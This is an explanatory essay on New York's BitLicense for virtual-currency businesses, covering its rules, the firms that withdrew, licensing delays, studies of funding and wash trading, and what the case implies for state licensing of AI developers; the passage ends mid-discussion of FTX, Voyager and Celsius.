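# New York's BitLicense as a Warning Against State Licensing of AI

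## What the BitLicense requires and why it is cited against AI licensing

The BitLicense is a license that New York State has required of virtual-currency businesses since 2015. Virtual currency means bitcoin and other digital units that people use to make payments or store value. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers, wrote the rule and decides who receives a license. New York was the first US state to create a special license for such businesses, and a number of them stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply. Opponents of licensing artificial intelligence (AI) can cite this as a warning that if a state made AI developers wait for permission, they might leave too, and residents would lose useful products.

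### How the rule came about

Bitcoin firms already faced regulation before New York acted, as Jerry Brito and Eli Dourado (2014) described in *Comments to the New York Department of Financial Services*, written for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. In March 2013 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) had found that certain virtual-currency businesses were money services businesses. Such businesses typically need a money transmitter license from every state in which they operate, and state regulators were trying to fit bitcoin firms into those older statutes. DFS chose to write a separate rule for them.

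The agency gave notice on November 14, 2013, that it would hold a hearing on virtual currencies and might issue a "BitLicense". It held hearings in January 2014. Benjamin Lawsky, then superintendent of DFS, stressed the need for a stable marketplace, according to *New York State Adopts "BitLicenses" and Comprehensive Rules for Virtual Currency Firms* (2015), an advisory by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The first draft appeared on July 17, 2014. Lawsky said he aimed to protect consumers and root out illegal activity "without stifling beneficial innovation".

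DFS released a revised draft in February 2015. *Blackline against February 2015 Reproposal*, a markup by another law firm, Davis Polk, compares that draft with the final text. DFS released the final text on June 3, 2015, and it took effect on June 24. Firms already in business had 45 days from then, until August 8, to apply. The rule was still in force in June 2026, when the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate last checked.

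Lawyers at the time saw the rule as radical. According to Baker McKenzie's *The New York BitLicense in Brief* (2018), the rule is meant to make the state a gatekeeper for a high-risk business, making sure that companies are structurally sound and have protections against fraud, money laundering and hacking.

### What the final text requires

Several well-known complaints about the BitLicense concern wording that DFS dropped or softened before June 2015, so the final text is the one to read. That text, the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Virtual Currencies*, or Part 200 of Title 23 of the state's regulations, forbids anyone to carry on "Virtual Currency Business Activity" without a license. Five activities count:

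- transmitting virtual currency, or receiving it in order to transmit it;
- storing or holding it for other people, or keeping control of it for them;
- buying and selling it as a customer business;
- exchanging it for ordinary money, or for another virtual currency, as a customer business;
- controlling, administering or issuing a virtual currency.

Writing and distributing software does not by itself require a BitLicense, and neither does accepting bitcoin as payment for goods or buying it as an investment.

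The rule applies to any of the five activities "involving New York or a New York Resident", and it defines a resident as anyone who lives, is located, has a place of business or does business in the state. A company in California with customers in Brooklyn therefore needs a license. The Center for Financial Stability's *NY Department of Financial Services Releases Final Rules* (2015) drew attention to this reach when the rule came out. A firm cannot escape the rule by moving its offices out of New York unless it also gives up its New York customers.

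An applicant pays $5,000, which DFS keeps even if it denies the application. The firm must also supply financial statements, its written compliance policies, a background report by an outside investigator on each senior officer and large shareholder, and fingerprints for those people and for every employee with access to customer funds. The superintendent then investigates the firm's finances, experience and character. DFS has 90 days to decide after the superintendent deems the application complete, and the superintendent may extend that period. An existing firm that applied by the August deadline could keep serving New Yorkers unless DFS turned it down, but a new firm had to wait for approval.

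A licensee's duties continue for as long as it holds the license. The rule sets no fixed minimum for capital. DFS decides the amount for each firm after looking at its assets, debts, business volume and risks, so a founder cannot work it out from the rule alone. The firm must also keep a surety bond or a trust account in dollars for its customers' benefit. It must hold all the virtual currency it owes them and may not lend any of it out.

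A licensed firm must keep records for at least seven years. For each transaction, they must include the amount, the precise time, the fees, and the names and physical addresses of the firm's customers. The firm must record the same details for other parties "to the extent practicable". DFS examines the firm at least once every two years. The firm must also file quarterly financial statements and an audited annual statement.

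The money-laundering section requires a written program, yearly independent testing, and checks on each customer's identity. The firm must notify DFS within 24 hours if one person's exchanges between virtual currencies exceed $10,000 in a day, unless federal law already requires a report. The firm must also appoint a chief information security officer, test its systems with simulated attacks every year, and assess them for vulnerabilities every quarter.

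In April 2023, DFS added to licensees' costs by adopting a regulation under which it charges them for their supervision, according to Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023). Banks and other firms under DFS supervision already paid such charges. The regulation came too late to have affected what firms did in 2015.

The provisions on changes after licensing bear most directly on AI. A licensee needs the superintendent's written approval before it offers a "materially new product, service, or activity" in New York, or materially changes an existing one. An exchange that sold bitcoin and wanted to start storing it for customers would probably have to send DFS a written plan and wait for an answer, and this section sets no deadline for one. Mergers and any change of control also need advance approval, but for these DFS has a deadline of 120 days from a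 complete application, which can be extended. Because the rule presumes that anyone with ten percent of a firm's voting stock controls it, an investor who buys a stake of that size in a startup must obtain approval or ask DFS to find that the stake does not amount to control.

A company's one alternative to a BitLicense is a charter under New York's Banking Law. The rule exempts chartered companies if the superintendent approves their virtual-currency business. A firm can thus seek a trust charter, a limited-purpose banking charter from DFS, but it still needs DFS's permission before it opens.

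### Licensing, registration and transparency laws

Arguments about regulating AI often conflate rules that work in different ways. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools, each with its own technical and institutional difficulties.

Licensing, such as the BitLicense, forbids an activity until a regulator has approved the applicant. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) proposes a counterpart for AI, an "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act" that would require a license for high-risk systems.

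Registration requires a firm to give a regulator its details, but the firm does not have to wait for approval. Money services businesses register with FinCEN this way.

A transparency law requires firms to publish or report information but lets them operate in the meantime. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is a law of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with laws in California and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

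All three can be expensive to comply with and can carry penalties. But only licensing makes a firm wait for the regulator's decision before launching, so a slow regulator can keep the firm out of the market.

### What Mercatus scholars told DFS in 2014

Brito and Dourado sent DFS their comment on August 14, 2014, four weeks after the first draft appeared. The comment is friendlier than its later anti-BitLicense reputation might suggest. They congratulated Lawsky and the department on their forward thinking, called the moment historic, and praised the draft's use of disclosure to protect consumers. They wrote that, with the right changes, New York was "sure to become a major hub for virtual currency innovation".

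One of Brito and Dourado's two main objections was that the draft, although it did much to account for the peculiarities of virtual currencies, made too little allowance for how software firms innovate. Such a firm might begin with one person in a bedroom, launch a basic version of a product, and change its business model when the first idea failed. They borrowed the phrase "permissionless innovation" from Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, to describe the freedom to try things without first persuading a gatekeeper. They pointed out that Tim Berners-Lee did not have to explain hypertext to a telephone executive before launching the World Wide Web. On this view, the requirement to seek approval for each material change was among the draft's worst features.

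They also argued that the BitLicense should be no more burdensome than the money transmitter license that virtual-currency firms would otherwise have needed, but in several ways it was. Money transmitters needed no approval for material changes to their business and faced no comparable capital requirement. Brito and Dourado knew of no other financial regime that imposed the separate obligations of banks, money transmitters and broker-dealers on a single activity. They also warned that heavy rules could be self-defeating, because bitcoin users could deal directly with one another, where the regulator could not observe them.

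The table sets some of the changes they sought beside the final text.

| Draft of July 2014 | Change sought | Final text of June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical addresses of all parties to every transaction | Identify the firm's own customers only | Customers' addresses; other parties' "to the extent practicable" |
| Fingerprints and photographs of all employees | Fingerprints of applicants only | Owners, officers, and employees with access to customer funds |
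| "Securing" currency for others counts as regulated activity, which might include makers of wallet software | Cover only firms with full custody | The word "securing" is gone, and software development is outside the rule |
| No exclusion for non-financial uses, such as a digital notary service | Exclude them | Excludes non-financial transmissions of nominal amounts |
| Prior approval for material changes | Delete it, or accept notice within 45 days | Prior approval remains |
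| No easier entry for startups | Exempt firms handling under $5 million a year or holding under $1 million; let applicants operate while they wait | No exemption by size; DFS may grant a two-year conditional license |
| Unclear whether a firm also needs a money transmitter license | One license should be enough | Still unclear from the text |

Other critics had raised some of the same points, so the match does not prove that this comment led DFS to make the changes. Brito and Dourado also asked for a second round of comments, and DFS did publish a second draft. The table shows fairly clearly that DFS relaxed its rules on who needs a license and what firms must collect, but still required prior approval for new products. Criticism of the BitLicense today over addresses or fingerprints therefore applies largely to the draft, while the complaint about prior approval applies to the rule that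 New York enacted.

### From bitcoin to AI

The 2014 comment is about virtual currency, and it accepts licensing. Its parity test has no obvious use for AI, since AI developers have no existing license to compare a new one with. Its argument about permissionless innovation applies much better. AI companies also release early, revise often and change direction, so a rule requiring approval for every material change would face the same objection. As a fallback, Brito and Dourado proposed replacing prior approval with notice within 45 days, which would have changed that part of the rule from licensing to something close to registration.

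The argument from the BitLicense to AI is best treated as a general one, because different sources make different parts of it. FEE, a free-market educational foundation, argued that other states would be wise to avoid New York's onerous cryptocurrency rules. After Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at a Senate hearing, the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity opposed a license for AI products in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. It argued that compliance costs would hinder competition and help China catch up with the United States. According to the National Law Review, critics of the RAISE Act have predicted that AI companies may leave New York or make their products unavailable there. City Journal (2026), the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, likewise expects the state's AI rules to speed up a "business exodus", though it does not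 mention the BitLicense.

The RAISE Act is a transparency law, so these predictions about it go beyond the case against licensing. The same history can also support a more favorable view of state rules. The trade publication PYMNTS contrasts New York's focus on protecting crypto consumers with Wyoming's effort to attract crypto firms, and suggests that the federal government can learn from such differences how each approach works in practice.

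Assembled from these parts, the case against a state AI license rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. *The license drove firms away.* Firms must have left because of the rule, and "left" can mean two things. Service withdrawal is a decision to stop serving New York customers, wherever the firm is based. Relocation is a move of offices or staff out of the state. A company in San Francisco can withdraw its service without moving a single desk.

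2. *Their departure did harm.* A gatekeeper exists to keep some firms out, so a shorter list of firms is not a loss in itself. The harm has to show up somewhere, for instance in fewer services for customers or less investment in New York startups, and it has to outweigh whatever protection customers gained.

3. *The license's design caused the harm.* Prior approval, capital requirements that DFS sets firm by firm, and the possible need for a second license are features of the design. Slow processing by an agency new to the subject is not, and nor is a slump in the bitcoin market. If those were the main causes, a better-run license might have avoided the damage.

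4. *A state AI license would share that design and its conditions.* The conditions include how small the firms are and how cheaply they can cut off customers in one state. A license that applied only to a handful of very large developers, and let them update their products without asking again, would have much less in common with the BitLicense than one that made every AI startup apply.

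## What company announcements and licensing records show

Bitcoin firms that already served New Yorkers had to apply for a BitLicense by August 8, 2015, or stop. Many of those that stopped said so publicly, so there is good evidence on the first premise, that the license drove firms away. WAMC, a public radio station in Albany, named eleven: Bitfinex, BitQuick, BTCGuild, Eobot, Genesis Mining, GoCoin, Kraken, LocalBitcoins, Paxful, Poloniex and ShapeShift. SiliconANGLE's *Bitcoin Weekly 2015 August 12* (2015) added the exchanges Coinfloor and Bitcoinpaygate. By October 2016, Marco Santori, a lawyer for digital-currency companies, put the number avoiding New York at 15 or more, according to a Reuters story in Fortune, *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (2016).

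### Who left and who stayed

Bitcoin blogs called this a "mass exodus", which suggests firms packing up their offices. What most of them did was block customers.

| Firm | What it did in New York |
|---|---|
| Bitfinex (Hong Kong) | Ended virtual-currency services for residents |
| Kraken (San Francisco) | Withdrew its service |
| ShapeShift (Switzerland) | Suspended service and sent New York visitors to a protest page |
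| BitQuick, GoCoin | Sent New York visitors to the same protest page |
| LocalBitcoins | Barred users from New York |
| Genesis Mining | Blocked New York internet addresses |
| Paxful, Poloniex | Stopped serving New York customers |
| BTCGuild, Eobot | Left, according to press lists that give no details |

Kraken, Bitfinex and ShapeShift had their headquarters outside New York, so they withdrew service rather than relocating. There is also little evidence that the other departing firms relocated. Roberts (2015), in *Behind the "exodus" of bitcoin startups from New York*, wrote that leaving meant "literal moving trucks" for some firms with headquarters in the state, but named none of them. The law firm Proskauer wrote in 2018 that the application had "reportedly" compelled some blockchain businesses to relocate.

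Xapo, which stored bitcoin for customers, moved its headquarters to Switzerland in May 2015. It said fear of regulation was not the reason, according to *Bitcoin company ditches New York, blaming new regulations* (Roberts, 2015). Xapo received a BitLicense three years later.

Customers could lose a lot even if no office moved. SiliconANGLE put Bitfinex's share of bitcoin trading at almost 20 percent. Bitfinex's *BitLicense Restrictions for New York Customers* (2015) gave residents until August 15 to withdraw their virtual currency, after which the exchange would convert the rest into dollars for them to collect. Kraken's departure probably mattered less because, as Finance Magnates' *Bitfinex, Kraken Latest to Pull out of NY* (2015) noted, it did not let US residents trade in dollars.

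Unbank, which ran bitcoin ATMs, also left New York. It switched off all its machines in the state on August 7, including its first, in Albany. Its chief executive, Emilio Pagan-Yourno, told WAMC it would take a great deal of time and effort before the company tried to come back.

The firms gave different reasons for leaving, which bears on whether the license's design was at fault. Kraken said in a statement that CFO quoted that the license came "at a price that exceeds the market opportunity of servicing New York residents". It also complained that a license would not guarantee it a bank account or protect it from unlicensed competitors, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex Cut Services in New York*.

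ShapeShift, which let people swap currencies without opening an account, objected on principle. Its chief executive, Erik Voorhees, said the data collection New York required was unethical and dangerous. DFS replied that part of the bitcoin community would oppose even "pretty standard" oversight, such as controls on money laundering. A cheaper and faster license with the same identity checks would probably not have kept ShapeShift in the state.

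Roberts pointed out that most of the best-funded companies stayed, including Coinbase, Circle, itBit and 21 Inc. Bitreserve, a South Carolina company with New York clients, and the New York exchange Coinsetter also stayed. Circle received the first BitLicense in September 2015, although SiliconANGLE had thought it might block New Yorkers. Coinsetter's application was still pending when Kraken bought the company in January 2016. Kraken's founder, Jesse Powell, said that the application would not transfer and that he did not intend to reapply.

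### What an application cost

BitQuick's founder, Jad Mubaslat, said even the $5,000 application fee was "a deep expense" for a new startup. The larger cost figures that critics quote come from individual companies.

The best-known estimate of the cost of applying for a BitLicense is $100,000, from George Frost, chief legal officer of the exchange Bitstamp. Bitcoin Magazine's *While Other Companies Leave NY, Coinbase Submits BitLicense Application* explained that this covered Bitstamp's fees, legal costs and labor, but not the cost of complying afterwards. The figure later circulated as a general price. *New York's Relaxed BitLicense Could Still Take Lessons From Wyoming's Permissive Approach*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, put the cost at "upwards of $100,000 in legal fees", although Frost's total also included other fees and labor.

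Coinsetter said it had spent nearly $50,000 on its BitLicense application. MonetaGo, a blockchain software company, gave a similar figure and said that preparing the documents took 1,200 hours of staff time. It spent another 2,000 hours on a compliance program the license required. Wieczner (2018) reported in *Inside New York's BitLicense Bottleneck* that MonetaGo then withdrew its application in April 2018 after concluding that the license did not apply to its business.

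The three firms estimated these costs themselves, and nobody appears to have audited the figures. The estimates are still plausible, and costs of that size would have been serious for a small company. ShapeShift had raised just under $1 million when it left, so even Coinsetter's bill would have taken about a twentieth of its funding.

The claim that an application took 5,000 pages has much weaker support. WAMC reported it without giving a source. The form had 31 pages, and lawyers told Reuters that a completed application could run to 500. Chad Cascarilla, head of Paxos, the company behind itBit, remembered "1,000 pages double-sided" in an interview with CoinDesk (2020), but Paxos was applying for a trust charter, not a BitLicense. In the same article, Bitstamp said that being able to serve New York clients had helped it gain revenue.

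### How long DFS took

By the end of October 2016, DFS had issued two BitLicenses, to Circle and Ripple, and two trust charters. Fifteen applications were pending, firms had withdrawn four, and DFS had denied four.

Lawsky had left the agency just after the rule took effect, and some senior staff who knew the BitLicense left soon after. The next superintendent, Maria Vullo, did not take over until June 2016. People familiar with the process told Reuters that it had lost some momentum because of the gap. DFS disputed that departures had slowed the work, saying largely the same team was handling applications. Vullo said reviews had to be thorough because real money was at stake.

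Licensing remained slow under Vullo. Coinbase received its license in January 2017 and the Japanese exchange bitFlyer in November. Genesis Global Trading, a different company from Genesis Mining, applied in August 2015 and waited until May 2018 for its license. The payments company BitPay had to resubmit its paperwork because a financial quarter ended before DFS answered. When Wieczner asked how many applications were pending, the DFS press office told her to file a freedom-of-information request.

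Wieczner calculated that at this rate DFS would need until 2027 to process the estimated 15 remaining applications. DFS soon sped up, and by June 2020 it had approved 25 companies, according to CoinDesk's *BitLicense Recipients* (2020). Six of these were trust companies, so there were 19 BitLicenses, although law firms often give the number as 25.

People can disagree about how much of the delay came from licensing itself. Japan began licensing cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2017 and had issued 16 licenses by the start of 2018, so a regulator can require permission and still move quickly. Arnold Spencer, general counsel of the bitcoin ATM operator Coinsource, had been waiting for a license since the summer of 2015. He told Wieczner that no single New York requirement was unreasonable, "but it can't be a three-year process", and that the DFS staff could use more resources. Both points suggest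 a better-staffed agency could have avoided much of the delay.

Reuters also contrasted New York with Washington State, which had licensed seven virtual-currency companies since 2013 under its money transfer law. That is about two a year, hardly faster than DFS.

The rule's design did contribute, however. The 90-day limit runs only from a complete application, so DFS could keep asking for revisions without breaching it. Coinsource received letters of up to five pages about every other month.

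The wait was much easier for firms already operating in New York, since most could continue in the meantime. The National Law Review (2019) praised this "safe harbor" as friendly to industry, but firms relying on it could still be denied. In April 2019, DFS denied both applications from the exchange Bittrex after an extended trial period, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

Startups faced a greater risk. Patrick Murck, a lawyer and fellow at Harvard, told Reuters that they might have trouble raising money or expanding without a license. Few newcomers seem to have applied. DFS had 22 applications by mid-August 2015 and 26 by June 2016. This fits the critics' claim that the rule discouraged entry, though some firms may have been waiting to see how the first applicants fared.

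A later audit weakens the defense that DFS took so long to review applications because it was thorough. In January 2024 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported missing financial and tax information and long gaps between DFS's risk assessments of applicants and their approval, according to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024). Blockworks' *New York comptroller says the financial regulator 'needs to do more'* reports that two of eight applicants in the audit's sample had not completed fingerprinting. DFS answered that the problems predated its current leadership and that it had dealt with them, but the comptroller replied that several remained. The audit covered July 2018 to July 2023, so it offers little evidence about the slowest years.

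### Reforms and later licensees

DFS set up a Research and Innovation division in 2019, and the division issued several licenses in its first two months. In June 2020, on the rule's fifth anniversary, DFS announced changes and proposals that included guidance on adding new coins and a framework for conditional licenses. The 2015 text had allowed conditional licenses, but DFS had not yet made them a regular route for newcomers. *New York Publishes New Guidance and Proposed Changes to BitLicense* (2020), by the law firm Steptoe, called the changes and proposals the most significant since 2015.

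Another of the 2020 initiatives addressed the complaint about startups. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New York Announces Five BitLicense Initiatives* (2020), the State University of New York would create a DFS-authorized entity, and its campuses would then help local firms, including student startups. These measures amount to an admission that the original process had served small firms poorly.

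DFS also sought money for staff. Superintendent Adrienne Harris said the supervision charges authorized by a 2022 law would help DFS build expertise, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Law Gives NYDFS Authority* (2022). DFS still had difficulty keeping specialists. Blockworks reported that the department spent several months looking for a head of its virtual-currency unit before hiring Peter Marton in December 2021, and that he later left for the private sector.

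By May 2026, "more than two dozen" companies had received BitLicenses, according to Nilson Report's *Mastercard Approved for BitLicense in New York* (2026). That is a modest increase from 19 in June 2020. The report named Mastercard, PayPal, Robinhood, Coinbase and seven others. Circle added a trust charter in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Circle Adds New York Trust Charter to Growing Slate of Licenses* (2026). The trading firm B2C2, whose customers include banks and hedge funds, obtained a BitLicense in November, according to PYMNTS's *B2C2 Secures New York BitLicense to Unlock Crypto Trading for Banks* (2026).

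Large companies evidently still want access to New York. Kraken and Bitfinex both said in 2015 that they hoped to reopen there, but neither they nor any of the other nine companies that left are among the licensees named in these reports. The lists are incomplete, so one of them may have returned.

### Whether other states followed

If the BitLicense was plainly a mistake, other states should have avoided it, as the free-market foundation FEE advised. For years, most did. In 2016, Santori told clients to concentrate on California, where lawmakers had just withdrawn a second proposal to regulate digital-currency companies. As late as January 2024, CoinDesk described DFS as the only US regulator with comprehensive rules for crypto businesses.

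California eventually passed its own statute, the Digital Financial Assets Law. Bloomberg Government's *Digital Asset Companies Struggle Under Patchwork State Licensing* (2026), an article by three practicing lawyers, groups it with the BitLicense as a law written specifically for virtual currency. Many other states have extended their money transmission laws to digital assets or adopted separate statutes. New York's experience did not permanently deter the largest state from adopting special rules, though California's decision does not prove that its lawmakers admired or copied DFS's text.

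A firm that left New York in 2015 could serve the rest of the country under lighter rules, but that option has narrowed as more states have adopted their own requirements. The three lawyers write that companies now often launch products only in certain states because the rules differ so much.

DFS sees the wider interest in its approach as vindication. Harris said in late 2024 that Congress and foreign jurisdictions were borrowing from the New York framework because it was now "the gold standard", according to Blockworks' *New York continues to lead on state crypto regulations*. Voorhees had called the BitLicense "an absolute failure" in 2018, and Powell said New Yorkers had "missed out hugely" on the growth of cryptocurrency. None of the three is a neutral judge, since Harris ran DFS and the other two ran companies that had refused to apply for the license.

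Jerry Brito's view in 2016 was more mixed. He had co-written the 2014 Mercatus comment and by then headed Coin Center, a research and advocacy group for digital currencies. He told Reuters that the license's introduction had not lived up to its promise, but that companies that wanted to grow would find it hard to avoid a financial center like New York. The later arrival of PayPal and Mastercard supports the second point for large companies.

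### Firms that never started

Brito's prediction does not cover the companies that critics worried about most. Coin Center's *Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense's threat to innovation* argued in 2015 that the best-funded startups would manage to comply. Coin Center was concerned about tiny or merely potential startups in garages and dorm rooms, whose founders might look at the requirements and never try. These founders would not announce anything or apply for a license, so even a complete list of departures would omit them.

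The announcements also don't show how many New Yorkers used each service, or how many switched to Coinbase or another company that stayed. Some of the small firms that left might soon have failed anyway. To estimate how many startups New York lost, researchers need to compare the state with similar places that had no such rule, for instance by looking at venture investment in each before and after 2015.

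## What studies found about investment and customer protection

*Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024, revised May 2025) tested how the BitLicense affected the money that New York crypto firms raised from investors. The working paper, published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, found that these firms' funding rose relative to that of firms elsewhere. If the license had crippled New York startups, their funding should have fallen relative to other firms'.

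### How the study compared New York with other states

Investment in crypto was growing across the country, so New York firms would probably have raised more money after 2015 with or without the license. To allow for this, the study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in New York firms' funding with the change for similar firms elsewhere. Suppose the average New York firm's funding rose from $2 million to $5 million, while that of similar firms elsewhere rose from $2 million to $4 million. The estimated effect of the license would be the extra $1 million. This estimate is right only if funding for both groups would have grown by the same amount without the license.

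The funding data came from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment deals. The researchers matched crypto firms based in New York with firms in other states by age, line of business, type of deal, the chief executive's gender and education, and how much crypto regulation each state had. They tracked the resulting 152 firms every quarter for about two years before and after the rule. Startups raise money in occasional rounds, so the researchers measured each firm's running total.

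Two years after the rule, New York firms had raised on average 1.4 times as much as the matched firms, with both groups' totals set to the same level just before the rule. The basic regression, which controls for fixed differences between firms and nationwide changes in each quarter, gives a smaller estimate. Its coefficient of 0.228 on a logarithmic scale means that New York firms raised about 26 percent more than they otherwise would have (e^0.228 ≈ 1.26), or over $1.1 million per firm by the study's estimate.

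They then looked at which firms gained most. The first row of the table gives the effect on the average New York firm. Each of the other rows shows how much more one kind of firm gained than the rest.

| Effect on total capital raised | Basic estimate | With extra controls |
|---|---|---|
| Average New York firm | 1.26 times | 1.79 times, not statistically significant |
| Extra effect for firms under two years old | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
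| Extra effect for start-ups in their founding year | 5.7 times | 8.2 times |
| Extra effect for software firms | 2.7 times | 3.5 times |

The start-up figures are less dramatic than they look, because New York start-ups were far behind older firms before the rule. Combining that deficit with the gain puts start-ups 22 percent ahead, or about $925,000.

### Why a license might attract investors

The proposed explanation is information asymmetry, meaning that a founder knows much more about the quality of a venture than an investor can. A BitLicense application requires a detailed business plan, financial statements and a description of each service. If the rule made firms more transparent, it should have helped most where investors knew least, as with new firms, which have no track record, and software firms, which own little that an investor could value or seize.

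The investors' behavior fits this account. After the rule, foreign investors increased their investment in New York firms by about 70 percent more than American investors did. For investors that did not specialize in crypto, the extra increase was about 40 percent. Investment firms with fewer than five professionals also put in more. Among young New York firms, the money went disproportionately to those still operating in October 2023, which suggests that investors were choosing well.

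Hardly any firms had a license at the time, however, so investors could seldom rely on the regulator's verdict on a particular company. Aquilina and colleagues say they measured the new rule's effect on the whole sector, not the benefit of holding a license. They suggest that the rule could even have helped software firms that needed no license, because the platforms that used their software needed one. This is plausible, but they had no direct evidence of what investors learned.

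### How far the funding result can be trusted

The estimate of the average effect is the weakest part of the paper. With controls for each firm's characteristics and deals, it grows but becomes so imprecise that it is compatible with New York firms raising anywhere from half to six times as much as they otherwise would have. Part of the reason may be that one control is the paper's own index of how much crypto regulation each state had. The BitLicense raised New York's score on that index, so the control could absorb some of the effect being measured.

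The results for young firms and start-ups remain significant with the controls. Young and older firms in New York showed no clear difference in trend before the rule. Young firms then pulled ahead for five quarters before the gap leveled off.

In the first of two further checks, Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis as if California had introduced the license. Young firms, start-ups and software firms there showed no significant extra gain, so New York's pattern was not common to every center of venture capital. The average estimate for California firms was 0.208, which was close to New York's basic figure but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. That similarity is another reason to put more weight on the start-up result than on the average.

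The second check compared New York's crypto firms with the state's other financial technology firms, which the BitLicense did not cover. Crypto firms gained more, and again the start-ups among them gained most. The reported statistical uncertainty for these estimates is almost zero, which is hard to believe. It was calculated by grouping firms by city, and most New York firms are presumably in one city.

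A more basic problem is that only one state introduced the rule, so anything else that helped young crypto firms in New York between 2015 and 2017 could have produced the same result. The study's usual method of calculating uncertainty, which groups firms by state, also tends to overstate confidence when only one state changes its rules. The rule also affected some of the comparison firms, since exchanges among them with New York customers needed a BitLicense too.

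The study also doesn't settle whether the license discouraged people from starting companies. The authors think it encouraged them, because start-ups raised more money. But they measured funding per firm from records of deals, which, like the lists of departing firms, omit founders who gave up. If the license mainly deterred weaker founders, average funding could rise while the number of new firms fell. The authors also looked for young firms moving to New York, but had too little relocation data to learn much.

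The funding result is compatible with the departure of exchanges in 2015, because the study counts only firms headquartered in New York as New York firms, and Kraken, Bitfinex and ShapeShift had their headquarters elsewhere. Investors could have put more money into New York startups while New York residents lost access to exchanges based outside the state. The study therefore weakens the claim that the license deprived local startups of capital, but it does not show how much customers lost.

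### Regulation and funding in other states

The same paper also has a broader analysis of 49 states from 2010 to 2022. It compares how many of 15 kinds of crypto rule each state had with the money its crypto firms raised. In financial hubs, defined as states with above-median finance and insurance sectors, a count one standard deviation higher went with about 30 percent more capital. The paper found no significant relationship in other states. Wyoming, which passed many crypto laws but is not a financial hub, saw no sustained rise in venture funding.

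This is weaker evidence about licensing than it may seem. The index gives a point for requiring a special license, but also for exempting crypto income from tax or recognizing blockchain contracts. A high score can therefore mean that a state is welcoming, strict or both.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, if legislators regulate where they expect investment. To address this, the paper predicted each state's index from the rules in other states. The positive relationship in financial hubs remained. Outside them, one version of the test linked more regulation to significantly fewer deals, a sign of possible harm in a paper otherwise favorable to regulation.

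Aquilina and colleagues write that their results "apply more widely to any nascent technology or sector" and give artificial intelligence as an example. They did not study any AI companies, though, and their mechanism concerns firms that investors know little about, so it would fit an unknown AI startup much better than a developer whose models millions of people already use.

### Fake trading on supervised and unsupervised exchanges

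The second premise, that the firms' departure did harm, depends on whether the license protected customers as well as on funding. *Crypto wash trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares exchanges that DFS supervised with exchanges it did not. The study looked for trades in which the same party is both buyer and seller, which an exchange can use to look busier than it is. It estimated that if 70 percent of an exchange's reported volume was fake, the exchange moved up 46 places in a popular ranking, so customers could easily end up on a worse exchange than they thought.

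The sample covered about 448 million trades on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. DFS supervised three of them: Bitstamp, Coinbase and Gemini. The paper describes all three as BitLicense holders, although Gemini operates under a trust charter.

The researchers had no records of who made each trade, so they looked for statistical signs of fabrication. They first checked the leading digit of each trade's size. In many natural sets of numbers, about 30 percent begin with a 1, a pattern known as Benford's law. They then checked for rounding, because people like to trade round amounts, while software that generates fake trades usually picks random ones. On Bitstamp, for example, 16 percent of trades close to 0.02 bitcoin were for exactly that amount. Finally, they checked how often very large trades occurred.

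The three supervised exchanges passed the first-digit and rounding tests for every currency examined. Half of the 16 smaller unsupervised exchanges failed the first-digit test for at least one currency. The study estimated the volume of fake trading by treating the ratio of unrounded to round trades on the supervised exchanges as normal and counting any excess unrounded trades elsewhere as fake. By this measure, fake trades made up 77.5 percent of volume on the average unsupervised exchange.

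That number depends heavily on the method, which rests on the assumptions that the supervised exchanges are honest and that genuine customers elsewhere trade in much the same way. An earlier draft, *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), also estimated a lower bound of 16.3 percent from Benford's law alone. The two figures are far apart, though even the lower one would mean a serious problem.

The study also cannot show that DFS made the three exchanges honest. It has no data from before they were licensed, and honest exchanges may have been more willing to apply. All three were at least five years old, and the study found that older exchanges with more users generally faked less trading volume. DFS may still have had some influence, since it issued guidance on market manipulation in 2018.

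The sample includes two of the exchanges that left New York in 2015, Poloniex and Bitfinex, and neither looks like one of the worst offenders. Both showed normal rounding. Poloniex also passed the first-digit test, while Bitfinex failed it for two of the four currencies. The exchanges New Yorkers lost access to were therefore probably not outright shams.

### Whether the license kept out the platforms that failed in 2022

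Defenders of the BitLicense most often point to FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, which collapsed in November 2022. At an event that month, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Digital Asset Regulation* (2022), Peter Marton, then head of DFS's virtual-currency unit, said that FTX's American arm, FTX US, had neither a BitLicense nor a trust charter and was not operating in New York. He added that no DFS-supervised company had dealt in FTX's own token, which needed clearance under DFS rules. New Yorkers therefore had much less direct exposure than residents of states where FTX US operated.

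Axios' *New York regulator could set world standard for crypto* (2023) reports that FTX US applied to DFS for a trust charter in May 2022. Superintendent Adrienne Harris told the Brookings audience that the application was still pending when FTX failed. She later defended the slow process, telling Axios that "speed is not the right metric" and pointing to FTX as a firm that DFS had not licensed. Nobody knows what DFS would have decided, but the duty to wait for approval mattered because, under a registration or transparency law, FTX US could have opened in New York while officials were still reading its paperwork.

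Harris made a broader claim in May 2025, when she said that FTX, Voyager and Celsius "didn't pass our test and therefore couldn't do business in New York", according to CoinDesk's *New York Finance Watchdog Harris Says State's BitLicense Is Still a Global Standard* (2025). Court filings by New York officials contradict this for two of the three companies.

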